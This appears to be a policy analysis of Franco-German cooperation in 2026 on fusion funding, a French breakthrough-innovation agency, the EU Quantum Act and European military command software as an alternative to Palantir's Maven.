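In April 2026, the US Department of Energy and the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics agreed on ten years of joint research at Wendelstein 7-X, which the institute runs (Oxford, 2026, *US and Europe Lock In Decade-Long Stellarator Fusion Research Deal*). ITER should start operating in the 2030s and will not generate electricity. A commercial fusion plant therefore looks unlikely before the late 2030s, although some start-ups hope to be faster.

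### The Joint Declaration of Intent

Research ministers Dorothee Bär and Philippe Baptiste signed the fusion declaration on 17 July. Its full text does not appear to be public. In the German ministry's account, which Silicon Saxony reposted, the ministers recognise fusion as a "safe, sustainable, and carbon-neutral contribution" to future energy needs and reaffirm that they intend to cooperate more closely on research and innovation. Neither this account nor the Brühl declaration mentions specific fields of work, a joint body, a date or a sum. The Joint Research Action Plan, which sets priorities for new fusion projects, may be more specific.

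The ministers had promised a fusion memorandum by the end of 2025, so they had plenty of time to agree on details. The American agreement on Wendelstein 7-X, by comparison, specifies a machine, two responsible institutions and a period of ten years. A similar Franco-German project could, for example, let researchers from Greifswald and Provence work on each other's machines for a fixed number of years.

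The commitments are probably vague partly because the two countries already cooperate on fusion through ITER and EUROfusion, the European research consortium, and have less need of a new bilateral programme. They are also competitors. Bär said in May that Germany "should be home to the world's first fusion power plant", according to *Germany promotes fusion technology*. France can readily help with the physics, but it has no obvious reason to help Germany build the first plant.

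### What the €2.4 billion covers

The German government's €2.4 billion for fusion predates the Brühl declaration. The government announced the figure in May 2026, when it joined the IPCEI on innovative nuclear technologies, so the sum could be mistaken for the IPCEI's budget.

This sum is the total that the German government intends to spend on fusion in the current legislative period, which should end in early 2029. Bayern Innovativ's *Federal government promotes European fusion technology* (2026) shows that the IPCEI is one way to spend it. It is unclear how much will go through the IPCEI and how much will go to research institutes and test facilities.

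The €2.4 billion is probably not all new money. In October 2025 the German cabinet adopted a fusion action plan with more than €2 billion for research, infrastructure and demonstration projects by 2029, according to World Energy. The two sums have almost the same purpose and period, so the €2.4 billion is very likely an updated figure for the same plan, and adding them would count most of the money twice.

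The German research ministry published the funding rules on 24 August, according to Bayern Innovativ's *Germany is preparing funding for fusion projects under the European IPCEI* (2026). Companies with a site in Germany could submit project outlines until 15 October for work on superconductors, tritium, plasma heating, new materials and other parts of a future plant. Their projects must go beyond the global state of the art. After a national selection, the companies will look for partners in other EU countries in early 2027, and the European Commission must then approve the subsidies.

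The German government wants the projects to start in 2027. The schedule is tight because the search for partners and the Commission's approval must come first. A French company without a German site would need money from its own government, and it is unclear what France will contribute. In the Brühl declaration, the two cabinets mention cooperation on "nuclear technologies/fusion" through IPCEI projects but give no funding amount.

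### Fusion and the dispute over fission

The term "nuclear technologies/fusion" obscures an old disagreement between France and Germany over nuclear power. France gets around two thirds of its electricity from fission, and Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023. For years they argued in Brussels over whether EU energy and climate rules should treat nuclear power as favourably as wind and solar.

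In Toulon in August 2025, the two governments put most of this dispute aside. Germany would no longer use EU rules to oppose French nuclear power, according to the dpa report *Standing together for growth and security* (2025). In their economic agenda (Bundesregierung, 2025), the governments promised "non-discrimination" among all net-zero and low-carbon energy technologies. They repeated this promise almost word for word in Brühl and added a regular dialogue on the EU's energy framework for 2040. The energy passage of the Brühl declaration does not contain the word "nuclear", although nuclear power is plainly the main technology at issue.

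Germany's IPCEI funding is only for fusion, and the government expressly excluded fission projects. France can support new fission reactors under the same IPCEI if the Commission approves. The arrangement works because each country pays for its own projects and neither has to change its energy policy.

Fusion is also easier to defend in Germany than fission. A fusion plant cannot have a runaway chain reaction and leaves no spent uranium fuel, though its neutrons do make the reactor walls radioactive. The state of Hesse plans a laser fusion campus at the closed nuclear power station in Biblis, partly because its staff know how to handle radioactive material. But even if a fusion plant opens in the late 2030s, France and Germany still have to decide what to build before then, and the argument over fission could easily return when the EU negotiates its 2040 rules.

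### The task force on breakthrough innovation

The two governments use "breakthrough innovation" to mean a technology so much better than existing ones that it creates a new market. The task force from Toulon had to advise on a French agency for such projects. In October 2025, the French investment bank Bpifrance and SPRIND signed a memorandum on working together (SPRIND, *Accelerating breakthrough innovation together*, 2025).

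The heads of the two organisations, Nicolas Dufourcq and Rafael Laguna de la Vera, chaired the task force. Its 16 members included the economist Philippe Aghion and Fidji Simo, an executive at OpenAI. Bär, Baptiste and the French economy minister, Roland Lescure, received the final report at VivaTech in June 2026, according to SPRIND's *Is a French agency for breakthrough innovations coming soon?* (2026).

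The Franco-German Task Force on Breakthrough Innovation (2026) argues that France has enough public programmes but lacks the right kind of institution. France 2030, the country's investment plan, has €54 billion. Companies usually apply for such funding through calls for proposals, and expert panels choose which proposals to fund. The task force thinks this favours ideas that most experts already accept and applicants who are good at paperwork.

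Its model is DARPA, the American defence research agency founded in 1958. DARPA hires scientists and engineers for three to five years and lets them choose risky projects, fund several competing approaches and stop those that fail. The task force suggests supporting only new technologies that would be about ten times better than existing ones. It expects roughly a tenth of the projects to produce most of the value, so the government would have to judge the agency on its projects as a whole.

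The report's best example is DARPA's 2004 race for driverless vehicles. The prize was €0.9 million and the programme cost around €18 million. Every vehicle failed in the first year, but five finished the course in 2005, and a later race helped lead to Google's self-driving cars. The US transport department spent much more on ordinary grants in the same period and got only gradual safety improvements. The race is good evidence that competitions can work, but the task force chose it with hindsight, and DARPA has had many failures in six decades.

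DARPA also has a rich customer in the US Defense Department, which can buy the results of successful projects. Most civilian ministries can't promise to buy a new technology on a large scale. The task force admits this and notes that many people consider ARPA-E, DARPA's counterpart for energy, weaker for the same reason. The problem would be especially serious for fusion components, which nobody will need in large numbers until someone builds fusion power plants.

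SPRIND is the closest German equivalent, with around 170 employees and more than €300 million a year. A December 2023 law gave it more freedom in financing projects. According to the task force, an independent evaluation of SPRIND's work before that law praised its fast decisions and found that its projects often attracted further investment. The praise warrants some caution because SPRIND's director co-chaired the group that recommended copying SPRIND.

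The task force says that Germany would need several times SPRIND's budget to match DARPA's as a share of GDP. This seems exaggerated. DARPA receives about €4 billion a year, and the German economy is about a sixth the size of the American one, so a German equivalent would need around €650 million, roughly twice SPRIND's budget. The task force asks for funding "equal to the ambition" for the French agency but gives no figure.

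The task force's members disagreed about how to protect the new agency from political interference. Some wanted a supervisory board like SPRIND's, and others preferred to give the director direct access to a senior politician. They also disagreed about whether the agency needs its own law. A law would offer better protection but would take time to pass, and the task force wants the agency to start work "within months, not years".

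### How a SPRIND challenge works

The Franco-German roadmap is about SPRIND's competitions, which the agency calls challenges. SPRIND also funds some projects that inventors propose themselves. For each challenge, SPRIND sets a technical goal and leaves the method open. Teams from across Europe usually have six to eight weeks to apply. SPRIND's experts choose the most promising teams, which then present their ideas to an independent jury. The selection takes two weeks on average, and the winners get contracts immediately.

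A challenge has two or three stages. Often ten or more teams start, and each receives money for a first stage of several months to a year. The jury then reviews their progress and eliminates the weaker teams, and the rest receive funding for the next stage. Finalists can receive further grants or investment, and help finding private investors.

In September 2026 SPRIND and NADI, a new Dutch innovation agency, launched a challenge to use AI to shorten chip development from years to weeks. The challenge has €40 million, according to Tech.eu's *SPRIND and NADI launch €40M challenge to reinvent European chip design* (2026). If ten teams shared that equally, each would get €4 million whether or not its idea worked. If the agencies instead eliminated teams in stages, they could hypothetically give ten teams €1 million each, then five teams €2 million each, and still have €20 million for two finalists.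 Because the first grants can be small, SPRIND can afford to try unlikely ideas at the start.

Teams also keep their patents and other intellectual property. SPRIND receives only a limited licence and a right to use the technology if the company leaves Europe. The task force considers this important because start-ups can lose investors while negotiating over patents with a public institution.

### The roadmap and the missing French agency

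In the roadmap that Bär and Lescure signed in Brühl, the two countries agreed that SPRIND and the French agency would launch joint challenges. Public accounts of the roadmap give no topic, budget or starting date for these challenges. The task force had suggested aerospace, mobility, energy, security technologies, and food and life sciences, where both countries have strong industries. It also suggested AI infrastructure and advanced chips, for which it considers any single European country too small.

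The English and German versions of the Brühl declaration describe the agency's status slightly differently. The Franco-German Ministerial Council calls it "the upcoming French agency" in English, while the German translation that the Bundesregierung (2026) published calls it "im Aufbau befindlich" (being set up). The English version seems more accurate. In June, French ministers had publicly supported the idea, but the government had not officially announced an agency, according to Times Higher Education's *French innovation funder edges closer after ministerial backing* (2026).

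France does not appear to have founded the agency by early December 2026, almost six months after the task force asked for a quick start. No Franco-German challenge appears to have opened either. SPRIND has meanwhile gone ahead with other partners.

| Partner | Subject | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vinnova, Sweden | Defence against drones | Opened in late 2025 or early 2026 |
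| NADI, Netherlands | Chip design with AI | Launched in September 2026 with €40 million |
| Planned French agency | Not announced | Roadmap signed in July 2026; no challenge known |

The Dutch case is the most awkward for France. In June the task force described the Netherlands as still setting up its agency. Three months later, that agency launched a joint challenge in one of the fields the task force had recommended for Franco-German work. France and Germany cannot launch a joint challenge under the roadmap until France has an agency, unless Bpifrance or another French body takes on that role.

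French teams can already compete for SPRIND's money, because its challenges are open to all of Europe. A French agency would add French money, more programme managers and a second government willing to take risks. France would also have to accept that a joint jury might give most of that money to teams from other countries. The Swedish-German challenge has no national quotas, and the task force wants joint challenges to choose teams on quality alone. The European Space Agency gives each member state's industry contracts roughly in proportion to what the state pays in. Finance ministries usually find that arrangement easier to defend, and their preference for it may be the hardest obstacle to overcome once the agency exists.

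## The joint position on quantum technology

The paper on quantum technology that three French and German ministers signed in Brühl is about the Quantum Act, an EU law that the European Commission had not yet proposed. France and Germany did not promise joint competitions or funding in this field. The Commission published its proposal four months later, so the two texts can be compared in outline, although the Franco-German paper does not appear to be public.

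### What quantum technologies do

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each of which is 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, which can be in a combination of both states. A suitable algorithm makes the paths to wrong answers cancel out, so the machine can solve certain problems in far fewer steps than an ordinary computer. Simulating molecules and factoring very large numbers are the best-known examples. For most everyday tasks, a quantum computer would have no advantage.

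Quantum communication lets two parties exchange an encryption key as single particles of light. An eavesdropper who measures the particles disturbs them, so the parties can detect the interception and discard the key. Quantum sensors use atoms or electrons to measure tiny changes in gravity, magnetic fields or time. Submarines and aircraft could use these sensors to navigate without satellite signals.

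Governments link quantum technology to security mainly because of encryption. A large enough quantum computer could break the methods that protect most internet traffic, and a hostile state can already store encrypted messages to read later. The usual defence is post-quantum cryptography, new encryption methods that run on ordinary computers, so a country can protect its data without owning quantum hardware. But quantum technologies also have both civilian and military uses, and European Parliament Research's *Quantum act* (2026) concludes that they can strengthen or threaten the EU's sovereignty.

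*Tech-Souveränität*, a collection of expert statements from the Science Media Center (Kettemann, Gasser and colleagues, 2026), describes the uses of quantum computers and quantum communication as mostly hypothetical. Quantum sensors have found their first uses but are mostly immature. Pajot (2026), writing for Ifri, nevertheless thinks waiting would be a serious mistake because the technology so directly affects states' strategic autonomy.

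### The dialogue of 2025 and the declaration of May 2026

Companies and research institutes did much of the preparation. On 23 September 2025, less than four weeks after the Toulon council, more than 60 experts, managers and officials from both countries met in Paris and nearby Massy. The organisers were CEA (the French atomic and alternative energy research organisation), Fraunhofer, the French quantum computer maker Quandela, the French association Le Lab Quantique and QUTAC, a consortium of German companies that want to use quantum technology. Both embassies supported the event. *Building Today the Quantum Future of Europe* (Franco-German Dialogue of Quantum Technology Players, 2025) presents the organisers' conclusions under the motto "For and With the Industry".

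Quantum Zeitgeist's *Franco-German Dialogue Advances Quantum Computing and Quantum Technology* reports that the organisers concentrated on what industrial users need. This was a sensible choice because weak demand from industry is one of Europe's main problems, along with scarce private finance, according to the European Commission's *Quantum Europe Strategy* (2025). A carmaker that can name a problem it would pay to solve gives a start-up a goal and gives investors a reason to believe in the start-up.

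On 12 May 2026, CEA, Fraunhofer, Inria, the French research organisation CNRS and several other bodies took the next step by signing a declaration of intent in Paris. The German ambassador, Stefan Steinlein, hosted a reception there for more than 100 guests. CEA presented the event as a continuation of the agenda from Toulon.

The Quantum Insider's *High-Level French and German Officials Meet to Strengthen Quantum Ties* (2026) lists four aims of the declaration's signatories: to identify industrial uses, find ways for companies to adopt the technology on a larger scale, coordinate with policymakers and publicise commercial examples. None of these requires the two countries to build a machine together. The signatories are research and industry organisations, so the declaration does not commit either government.

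### What the position paper asks for

The Brühl declaration has three sentences on quantum technology. In them, the Franco-German Ministerial Council calls the technology important for sovereignty, the economy and national security, describes bilateral cooperation as "a nucleus for European leadership" and mentions the position paper. The passage includes no deadline or joint project.

Bär signed the paper for Germany, and Baptiste and Le Hénanff signed it for France. According to the German research ministry's statement, which Silicon Saxony reposted, the coordination is meant to build a complete innovation ecosystem and an industrial quantum value chain in Europe. Such a chain covers everything from components, such as lasers and cooling equipment, to finished computers and software.

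The most detailed public account of the paper is *EU Quantum Act needs procurement, funding, governance focus, say France and Germany* (Tar and Newman, 2026), from the news service MLex. According to it, the paper has seven priorities, including public procurement, financing, governance and international cooperation. The two governments want the EU Quantum Act to create a coordinated industrial strategy. They warn that Europe could lose its competitive edge without stronger governance, dedicated funding and more attention to technological sovereignty.

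It is unclear what the other three priorities are. The September 2025 dialogue also had seven topics, but companies and institutes chose those, so they are not a reliable guide to what the ministers signed.

The wishes France published separately are more specific. In a press release on its national programme, the French government said it would push for three things in the Quantum Act:

- large joint purchases of quantum computers by public bodies
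- technology roadmaps that match across countries
- pilot lines for quantum chips, where companies can try out production before they build a factory

France's stated aim was a "100% European" industry, free of other countries' export restrictions. That aim goes further than the two countries' common definition of digital sovereignty, which includes open markets. The joint paper may well contain a softer version of the French demands, since Germany has been more hesitant to favour European suppliers.

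The accounts of the paper contain no figure for the "dedicated funding" and no promise by France or Germany to pay more themselves. The EU's money comes largely from its members, and the two governments want national contributions to stay stable. Dedicated quantum funding would therefore have to come from new EU revenue or be taken from other EU spending.

### The Quantum Act and its delays

The Commission announced the Act in January 2025, in a plan to make the EU more competitive. It chose a regulation, a law that applies directly in every member state. The Commission asked for evidence in October 2025. Agence Europe's *European Commission opens initial call for evidence to shape its legislation* says the proposal was then due in the second quarter of 2026, but the Commission's *Call for Evidence for an Impact Assessment* gives the second half of that year.

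The later date was more accurate. In early November, The European Post's *Quantum Chip Makers Await The EU Quantum Act Due On 18 November* (2026) reported that the proposal was due on 18 November, but the Commission published it a week later, on 25 November. The delay gave France and Germany time to state their position before the Commission had finished its text.

The European Commission's *Commission proposes Quantum Act and new Sovereign Tech Equity Fund* lists the proposal's three pillars as excellent research, bringing the technology into use, and secure systems and supplies. A new Quantum Europe Framework Initiative would bring EU and national programmes together around shared priorities. The third pillar includes a coordinated move to post-quantum cryptography, with deadlines for the member states.

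| Subject | Franco-German paper, as Tar and Newman describe it | Commission proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial strategy | A coordinated strategy | Framework Initiative for EU and national programmes |
| Public procurement | One of the seven priorities | Preference for companies under EU control |
| Financing | Dedicated funding | No fixed budget; plans for a separate equity fund |
| Governance | Stronger governance | An existing EU body, EuroHPC, takes charge |
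| International cooperation | One of the seven priorities | Access for approved partners |
| Other three priorities | Not known | |

The proposal covers every subject the paper is known to address, but this is weak evidence that France and Germany influenced it. The Commission was already considering coordinated purchases in autumn 2025, and one of its early options was a single EU framework run through EuroHPC. The two governments were mostly supporting ideas already under discussion, much as they did with the satellite band.

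### Public procurement

The proposal is strictest on public buyers. They could buy quantum technology only from companies under EU control, or from partners the EU has approved through agreements with their home countries, according to *What the EU Quantum Act changes for quantum companies?* (Stanciuc, 2026). The rule also covers subcontractors. A company counts as EU-controlled only if no government, company or citizen from outside the EU controls it, so the European subsidiaries of American and Chinese groups would fail the test.

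The Science Media Center's introduction to the statements by Kettemann and colleagues describes a narrower restriction, which applies only to selected strategic infrastructure and industrial projects and lets other companies take part if they meet strict conditions. The difference matters to a university that wants to rent time on an American quantum computer.

The main argument for such a rule is that governments and public research centres are among the few customers for quantum computers today. If they order from European start-ups, those companies get income and a reference customer while private buyers wait. The rule would also make European start-ups less attractive to foreign buyers, because a start-up would lose access to public contracts if a foreign company bought it. Pajot counts foreign capture of start-ups among Europe's problems.

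But American companies sell some of the best machines. Fraunhofer, which helped organise the 2025 dialogue, began working with an IBM quantum computer near Stuttgart in 2021. Under the strict version of the rule, a similar purchase would need an agreement between the EU and the United States. CEPS (2026), a think tank in Brussels, warned in June that the EU could end up "fully sovereign and spectacularly non-competitive". The control test could also deter foreign investors, who would have to remain minority owners or accept that the company would lose its public customers.

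The proposal is closer to what France wanted than to Germany's usual preference for open markets. Germany's vote on this rule will be better evidence of the joint position than the paper is.

### Governance and money

EuroHPC, the EU partnership that manages Europe's public supercomputers, would run the Framework Initiative. It would also fund competitions to solve the main remaining engineering problems, according to Stanciuc. A separate EU chip partnership would remain responsible for quantum chips, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Bemutatták az uniós Quantum Act tervezetét* (2026).

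In its *Recommendations on the EU Quantum Act* (2025), the German digital association Bitkom instead called for a separate EU partnership for quantum technology. EuroHPC already exists, so it can start sooner than a new partnership, and quantum computers will probably work alongside supercomputers for a long time. But EuroHPC's experience is less relevant to quantum sensors and communication.

Funding is where the proposal falls furthest short of the Franco-German paper. It allocates no fixed budget, and the money would depend on the EU's next long-term budget, as Xinhua's *EU proposes Quantum Act to boost quantum technology industry* (2026) reports. That budget starts in 2028. Companies with market-ready projects could apply for "strategic project" status, which would make EU funding easier to get but would not guarantee it.

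The Commission also announced a Sovereign Tech Equity Fund, which would buy shares in companies working on quantum and other strategic technologies. It hopes to reach an initial target of €50 billion with the European Investment Bank, member states and private investors. The headline of Euronews' *EU unveils €50 billion quantum industry investment plans* (2026) is misleading because that sum is a target and would not all go to quantum. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen put the total cost of European technological sovereignty at €400 billion to €500 billion.

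### Whether two countries can be a nucleus

France and Germany have two of Europe's largest national quantum programmes. In 2021 France launched a strategy worth about €1.8 billion, including private and EU money. President Emmanuel Macron added €1 billion for quantum computing in May 2026 (Fontemaggi, *France announces billion-euro boost for quantum computing*, AFP, 2026). Germany invested about €2 billion between 2020 and 2024.

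The EU and its members together invested more than €11 billion in quantum technology in the five years to mid-2025. Funding under the French strategy and German spending over roughly the same years together come to about a third of that. With that share, France and Germany could form the core of a European effort, but they would need the other members in order to lead.

So far the two countries have mostly spent this money separately. Stanciuc cites an earlier French programme of €500 million for domestic companies as an example of member states pursuing their own national efforts. The French audit office judged in July 2026 that France had managed its strategy well but that international competition was outpacing it, according to The Quantum Insider's *French National Quantum Update* (2026). Better management of a national programme would not solve that problem, which is an argument for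 pooling money, but the Brühl documents contain no plan to do so.

Europe's main weakness in quantum technology is a lack of private investment. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2025) puts Europe's share of global private quantum investment at 5%, against more than 50% for the United States. In 2025 American quantum start-ups raised about €7 billion and their EU rivals €1.1 billion. European governments have announced more public funding than the United States, €8.6 billion against €5.3 billion. Around a third of the world's quantum companies are in Europe, so many of them must be small or short of capital. Unlike another position paper, large public orders or an equity fund might ease this shortage.

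Another objection is that other countries may resent two large members setting the terms. France and Germany have about a third of the EU's population. In the Council, where national ministers vote, a law normally needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65% of the population. The two would therefore need at least 13 others to pass their version, though they could block a text with as few as two partners.

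Several other member states have strong quantum industries and views of their own. The Dutch government's *Priorities for an Ambitious EU Quantum Act* (2026), published three months before Brühl, calls for faster innovation, investment and market uptake, and stresses the country's "unique position" in the international field. Technology Industries of Finland's *Recommendations for the EU Quantum Act* (2025) calls for light rules and for funding based on excellence and industrial demand rather than geographic balance. Countries without quantum companies have different interests, because a preference for European suppliers would narrow their choice and send their orders abroad, mostly to a few richer members. The Commission's plan for at least one acceleration centre in every member state seems partly intended to address this.

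Franco-German leadership is still possible. The Dutch aims are compatible with what is known of the joint paper, and France, Germany and the Netherlands already work together on quantum technology. In its *Recommendations on the EU Quantum Act*, a German industry federation calls for extending this collaboration. The two governments would have had a better claim to lead if they had signed the paper with the Dutch or offered to open part of their national programmes to companies from other countries.

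The European Parliament and the Council had only just received the proposal by early December 2026. The French government expects the Act in 2027. The hardest arguments will probably be about the control test and the budget, and France and Germany will have to agree on details of both that their public statements leave open.

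## The pledge on military AI and the sovereign digital backbone

France and Germany can hope to shape the market for quantum computers early because it still has few customers, but military command software already has an established American supplier. NATO bought Palantir's Maven Smart System in 2025, and press reports presented the one sentence on AI in the Nörvenich declaration as the Franco-German answer.

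### What the governments promised

The Franco-German Defence and Security Council says the two countries "will examine the development of a European sovereign digital backbone" to foster "data sovereignty", a term it does not define. They will consider "data-centric security, artificial intelligence and cloud solutions from both countries". The Council gives Arcadia, an AI-supported command-and-control system, as the French example, but refers only to "comparable German solutions" without naming any.

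Data-centric security protects each file or message, for instance with encryption and a label listing who may read it, rather than relying only on protecting the network. Two armies can then share a network without giving each other access to everything on it.

In its German translation, the Franco-German Defence and Security Council used "Aufbau" (setting up) where the English text has "development". The German defence ministry instead described an AI-supported European data analysis platform, which it said the two countries are examining. The platform would combine information from systems such as drones, satellites and radars.

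A backbone would normally be the storage, connections and shared data formats that many programs use, including data analysis platforms. French and German headquarters could share a backbone and exchange data while each kept its national software, but a common platform would probably require at least one army to give up software it already has or plans to buy. The governments did not settle whether they meant a backbone or a platform. That choice determines whether French and German suppliers can both win contracts or have to compete for the same one.

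The headlines went much further than the declaration. The Next Web's *France and Germany pledge to build a European rival* correctly quotes the pledge to examine a backbone, but its headline describes a pledge to build a rival to Palantir's military software. The article also calls Arcadia the starting point, whereas the declaration mentions it only as an example.

France and Germany promised to look at a European system and to consider each other's products when they do. They did not promise to build anything, to buy each other's software or to stop using American products. The declaration does not mention Palantir or Maven.

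### What such software does for a headquarters

A headquarters receives satellite images, radar tracks, drone video, intercepted signals and written reports, often through separate systems. Suppose a satellite photographs a column of vehicles near a bridge, and an hour later a drone films vehicles on a road ten kilometres away. Officers have to work out whether these are the same vehicles, whose they are and where they are going. If they do this by telephone and copying coordinates from one screen to another, the answer may be out of date by the time they have it.

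Command-and-control software converts the data into a common format, matches observations that probably belong to the same object and puts the result on a shared map. Image-recognition models can find vehicles in pictures, and language models can summarise reports. A wrong match is more dangerous on the shared map than in one officer's notes, because it reaches everyone who uses the map.

Some products also suggest what to do next. *Thales in ‘quite advanced’ talks with NATO countries on AI-powered command software* (Ruitenberg, 2026) describes HexaForce, which the French arms company Thales put on the market in September. When a headquarters identifies a threat, HexaForce can propose several courses of action, including strikes by air or land forces. An operator chooses one, and the software sends the mission to the unit carrying it out. Thales set a goal of letting users plan 1,000 target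 missions a day, ten times as many as before.

The company argues for AI mainly on grounds of scale. European armies that have been organising brigades of a few thousand soldiers now want to command corps of more than 100,000, which means processing far more data. French arms manufacturers made a similar case in a report summarised by Theatrum Belli, calling the deployment of AI in land operations critical. Thales and Safran helped write that report and would sell much of the equipment. But the armies' own behaviour supports the argument, since NATO and the French Army each began using such software without waiting for the other to finish.

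### Maven

The Maven Smart System comes from Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing military data with AI. It combines large amounts of battlefield data to help commanders identify targets and make decisions faster. NATO's operational command adopted it as an emergency purchase in March 2025, according to The Wald Brief's *Can Europe Escape Palantir?*, and staff began training on it that August. *France to test its own AI-powered battlefield command in June NATO exercise* (Ruitenberg, 2026) reports that Maven was the alliance's first command software with AI. By June 2026, NATO had connected it to more than ten of its other systems.

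Maven became much better known in March 2026, when American forces used it in operations against Iran. Palantir said publicly that 50 analysts could do work that had previously taken 2,000 people, and that the system had processed 1,000 targets within 24 hours. These figures don't show how many of the targets were correct.

They are also weak evidence of what NATO bought. General Patrick Justel, deputy chief of the French Army staff, said the alliance's version has different databases and functions from the American one and "certainly not the same performance". Justel was promoting a French alternative at the time, but it is plausible that the United States keeps some data and functions for itself.

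### Why governments worry about depending on it

Command software holds some of an army's most sensitive information, such as where its units are and what it knows about the enemy. According to Boursorama's *IA de défense* (2026), France's chief of defence staff said in October that Europe could not leave control of this data to China or the United States.

Germany's objection was more practical. On 28 April Vice Admiral Thomas Daum, head of the German military's cyber command, confirmed that the armed forces would not use Palantir for cloud services or military AI, according to The Wald Brief. Daum said it was "simply inconceivable at the moment" to give a company's staff access to the national database, although the armed forces were interested in the software's functions (Rommen, 2026, *NATO drills*).

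Daum's reason applies to company staff of any nationality, so a French supplier would also have to show that its system can run without its employees seeing the data. The words "at the moment" allow a different decision later. The refusal covers only Germany's own systems, and German officers in NATO headquarters still work in an organisation that uses Maven.

The other worry is that a supplier, or its government, could end the service. The US government's order of June 2026 on Anthropic's models made this risk easy to imagine less than five weeks before the Nörvenich meeting, although the order did not concern Palantir. An army would probably keep the software already running on its own servers, at least for a while, but it would lose updates and technical support, perhaps in the middle of a crisis.

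Other European countries have drawn different conclusions about Palantir. The Dutch state secretary for defence, Derk Boswijk, told parliament in June that a "fully fledged alternative" to Palantir must be available within two years, and the government is reducing its dependence while it looks for one. Denmark is reportedly looking for local products to replace a seven-year Palantir contract. But Poland recently signed a letter of agreement to equip its forces with the company's software. The Wald Brief counts 19 European countries that use a Palantir product.

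### ChapsVision and the intelligence services

Two decisions on intelligence software came shortly before the July meeting. The Next Web treated them as part of the same story, but they involve a different kind of program from the software used in a battlefield headquarters. Intelligence analysts use Palantir's Gotham, or the competing ArgonOS from the French company ChapsVision, to find connections in stored records, such as two suspects who used the same telephone or bank account. An investigation may take months, whereas a battlefield headquarters needs to know where units are now and send orders within minutes. A company can be good at making software for investigations without having a product for battlefield command.

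In mid-May 2026, German media reported that the BfV, Germany's domestic intelligence agency, had chosen a ChapsVision product over Palantir's. DW's *German intelligence offices snub US-owned Palantir software* (2026) notes that neither the agency nor the company had confirmed this. An interior ministry spokesperson said the agency chooses software for its capabilities, with "no focus on a particular manufacturer". So if the reports are right, the government did not publicly present the choice as a matter of sovereignty.

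In June Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced that the DGSI, the French domestic intelligence agency, would replace Palantir's tools with ArgonOS. The agency had used Palantir's Gotham software since 2016 and had renewed its contract for three years only six months before the announcement. The Next Web's *France’s intelligence service is dropping Palantir for a homegrown rival* notes that the government did not explain how the renewal fits with the decision to switch.

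According to the Wald Brief, ChapsVision had already won the first part of a DGSI tender in 2024, the second part was still open, and the renewal was meant to cover the transition. The two accounts are compatible, because no French candidate had an operational product by late 2025. The government published neither the value of the new contract nor a date for the changeover, and moving an intelligence agency's records to another system can take years.

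The Next Web later wrote that both countries' spy agencies had "dropped" Palantir, which overstates both cases. The DGSI had not yet made the change, and the BfV reportedly turned Palantir down for a new contract rather than ending an existing one. Police in several German states also use Gotham. The decisions show that a French company can win against Palantir in one market, but they provide little evidence about Arcadia.

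| Software | Maker | Main use | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gotham | Palantir | Intelligence analysis | DGSI plans to replace it; several German states use it |
| ArgonOS | ChapsVision | Intelligence analysis | Chosen for the DGSI; BfV reportedly chose a ChapsVision product |
| Artemis | Athea (Thales and Atos) | Processing military intelligence data | French project, with Thales as contractor |
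| Maven | Palantir | Battlefield command | In use at NATO |
| Arcadia | French armed forces with several companies | Battlefield command | In development |
| HexaForce | Thales | Battlefield command | On the market since September |

### What Arcadia does and who makes it

Justel called Arcadia "our response to Maven". The French Army, the general staff and the defence ministry's digital commission worked on it with Mistral AI, Safran.AI, Thales and Airbus. Public accounts do not explain which company made which part. Mistral probably contributed language models. Safran.AI, formerly the start-up Preligens, probably contributed the analysis of satellite and other geographic images.

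Outside Arcadia, Mistral and Airbus also agreed on 28 May to develop AI for aircraft, defence and space, including highly confidential military uses (Airbus, 2026). Mistral's work with the French defence ministry includes drafting arms contracts, planning naval missions and a robotic unit called Pendragon, according to *« Un véritable changement de paradigme »* (Thierry, 2026).

As part of its work on command software, the French Army made Berthier, a language model named after Napoleon's chief of staff. Staff officers use it to summarise information, find operational data and draft possible courses of action, but commanders make the decisions.

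The main technical difference between Arcadia and Maven is where the data is stored. Maven is more centralised, while Arcadia connects command posts to servers that the army takes into the field. These servers form a mesh, a network in which each part can communicate through several others. According to Justel, if the enemy destroys a server or cuts a connection, the rest of the network can continue on its own. This design is sensible for a war in which headquarters are targets, but servers in the field have less computing power than a large data centre, and separated command posts may hold conflicting information until they reconnect.

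Justel also wants Arcadia to be an open system. Ruitenberg quotes the general as saying that the army used to give a system to one manufacturer, and everything then had to go through that company, which owned all the data. In Arcadia, any manufacturer should be able to add its product, and nobody should have exclusive ownership of the data. If France keeps to this, German companies could contribute without the German armed forces having to accept a finished French product.

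By October the main contracts were still open. La Lettre's *Thales CEO Patrice Caine goes all-in to win billions* (2026) lists Thales, the Danish company Systematic and ChapsVision among the competitors. Arcadia will not enter service before the end of 2027, according to Lausson's *« Je pense qu'il faut refuser de dépendre de solutions américaines »* (2026). The "solution" in the July declaration was therefore a system that soldiers had tried in exercises. The companies that make the final version may not be the ones Justel listed in June.

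### The descent from Artemis

Arcadia builds on Artemis, a French project to process large amounts of defence data with AI. Ruitenberg dates Artemis to 2022, while The Wald Brief dates it to 2017. Both may be right, because the defence ministry announcement that Ruitenberg links to is about the launch of a later stage.

The project has a poor record. The French procurement agency, the DGA, started it to give French military intelligence a tool like Palantir's Gotham, which had impressed the military in Afghanistan. Athea, a joint venture of Thales and Atos, took over in 2019. Two years later a French member of parliament called the project "unworkable and unsuitable". Several estimates put its cost by 2024 at more than €120 million. The head of military intelligence described it as "a level of complexity beyond us", and the ministry considered ending it.

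In 2025 the French military ended another data project led by Thales and Sopra Steria and bought Systematic's command software, SitaWare, instead. This helps explain why Justel insists on an open system. It also shows that the French military will buy foreign software when a French product does not work.

Officials now describe Artemis as working. One military engineer told The Wald Brief that France should have something resembling a real alternative to Maven by 2027, but that Artemis could not yet designate targets. The Wald Brief considered the forecast optimistic, and the project's history supports that view. Arcadia may do better because the army is closely involved and several companies can compete, but it inherits the data work of a project that took about eight years to become useful.

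### The trial in Poland

France took Arcadia to NATO's Coalition Warrior Interoperability Exercise (CWIX) in Poland, which ran from 8 to 26 June 2026. The French Army had already tried Arcadia in exercises Dacian Fall in Romania and Orion 26 in France. NATO's communications agency describes CWIX as the alliance's largest interoperability event, where members and partners test whether their command systems and other information technology work together (NCIA, 2026).

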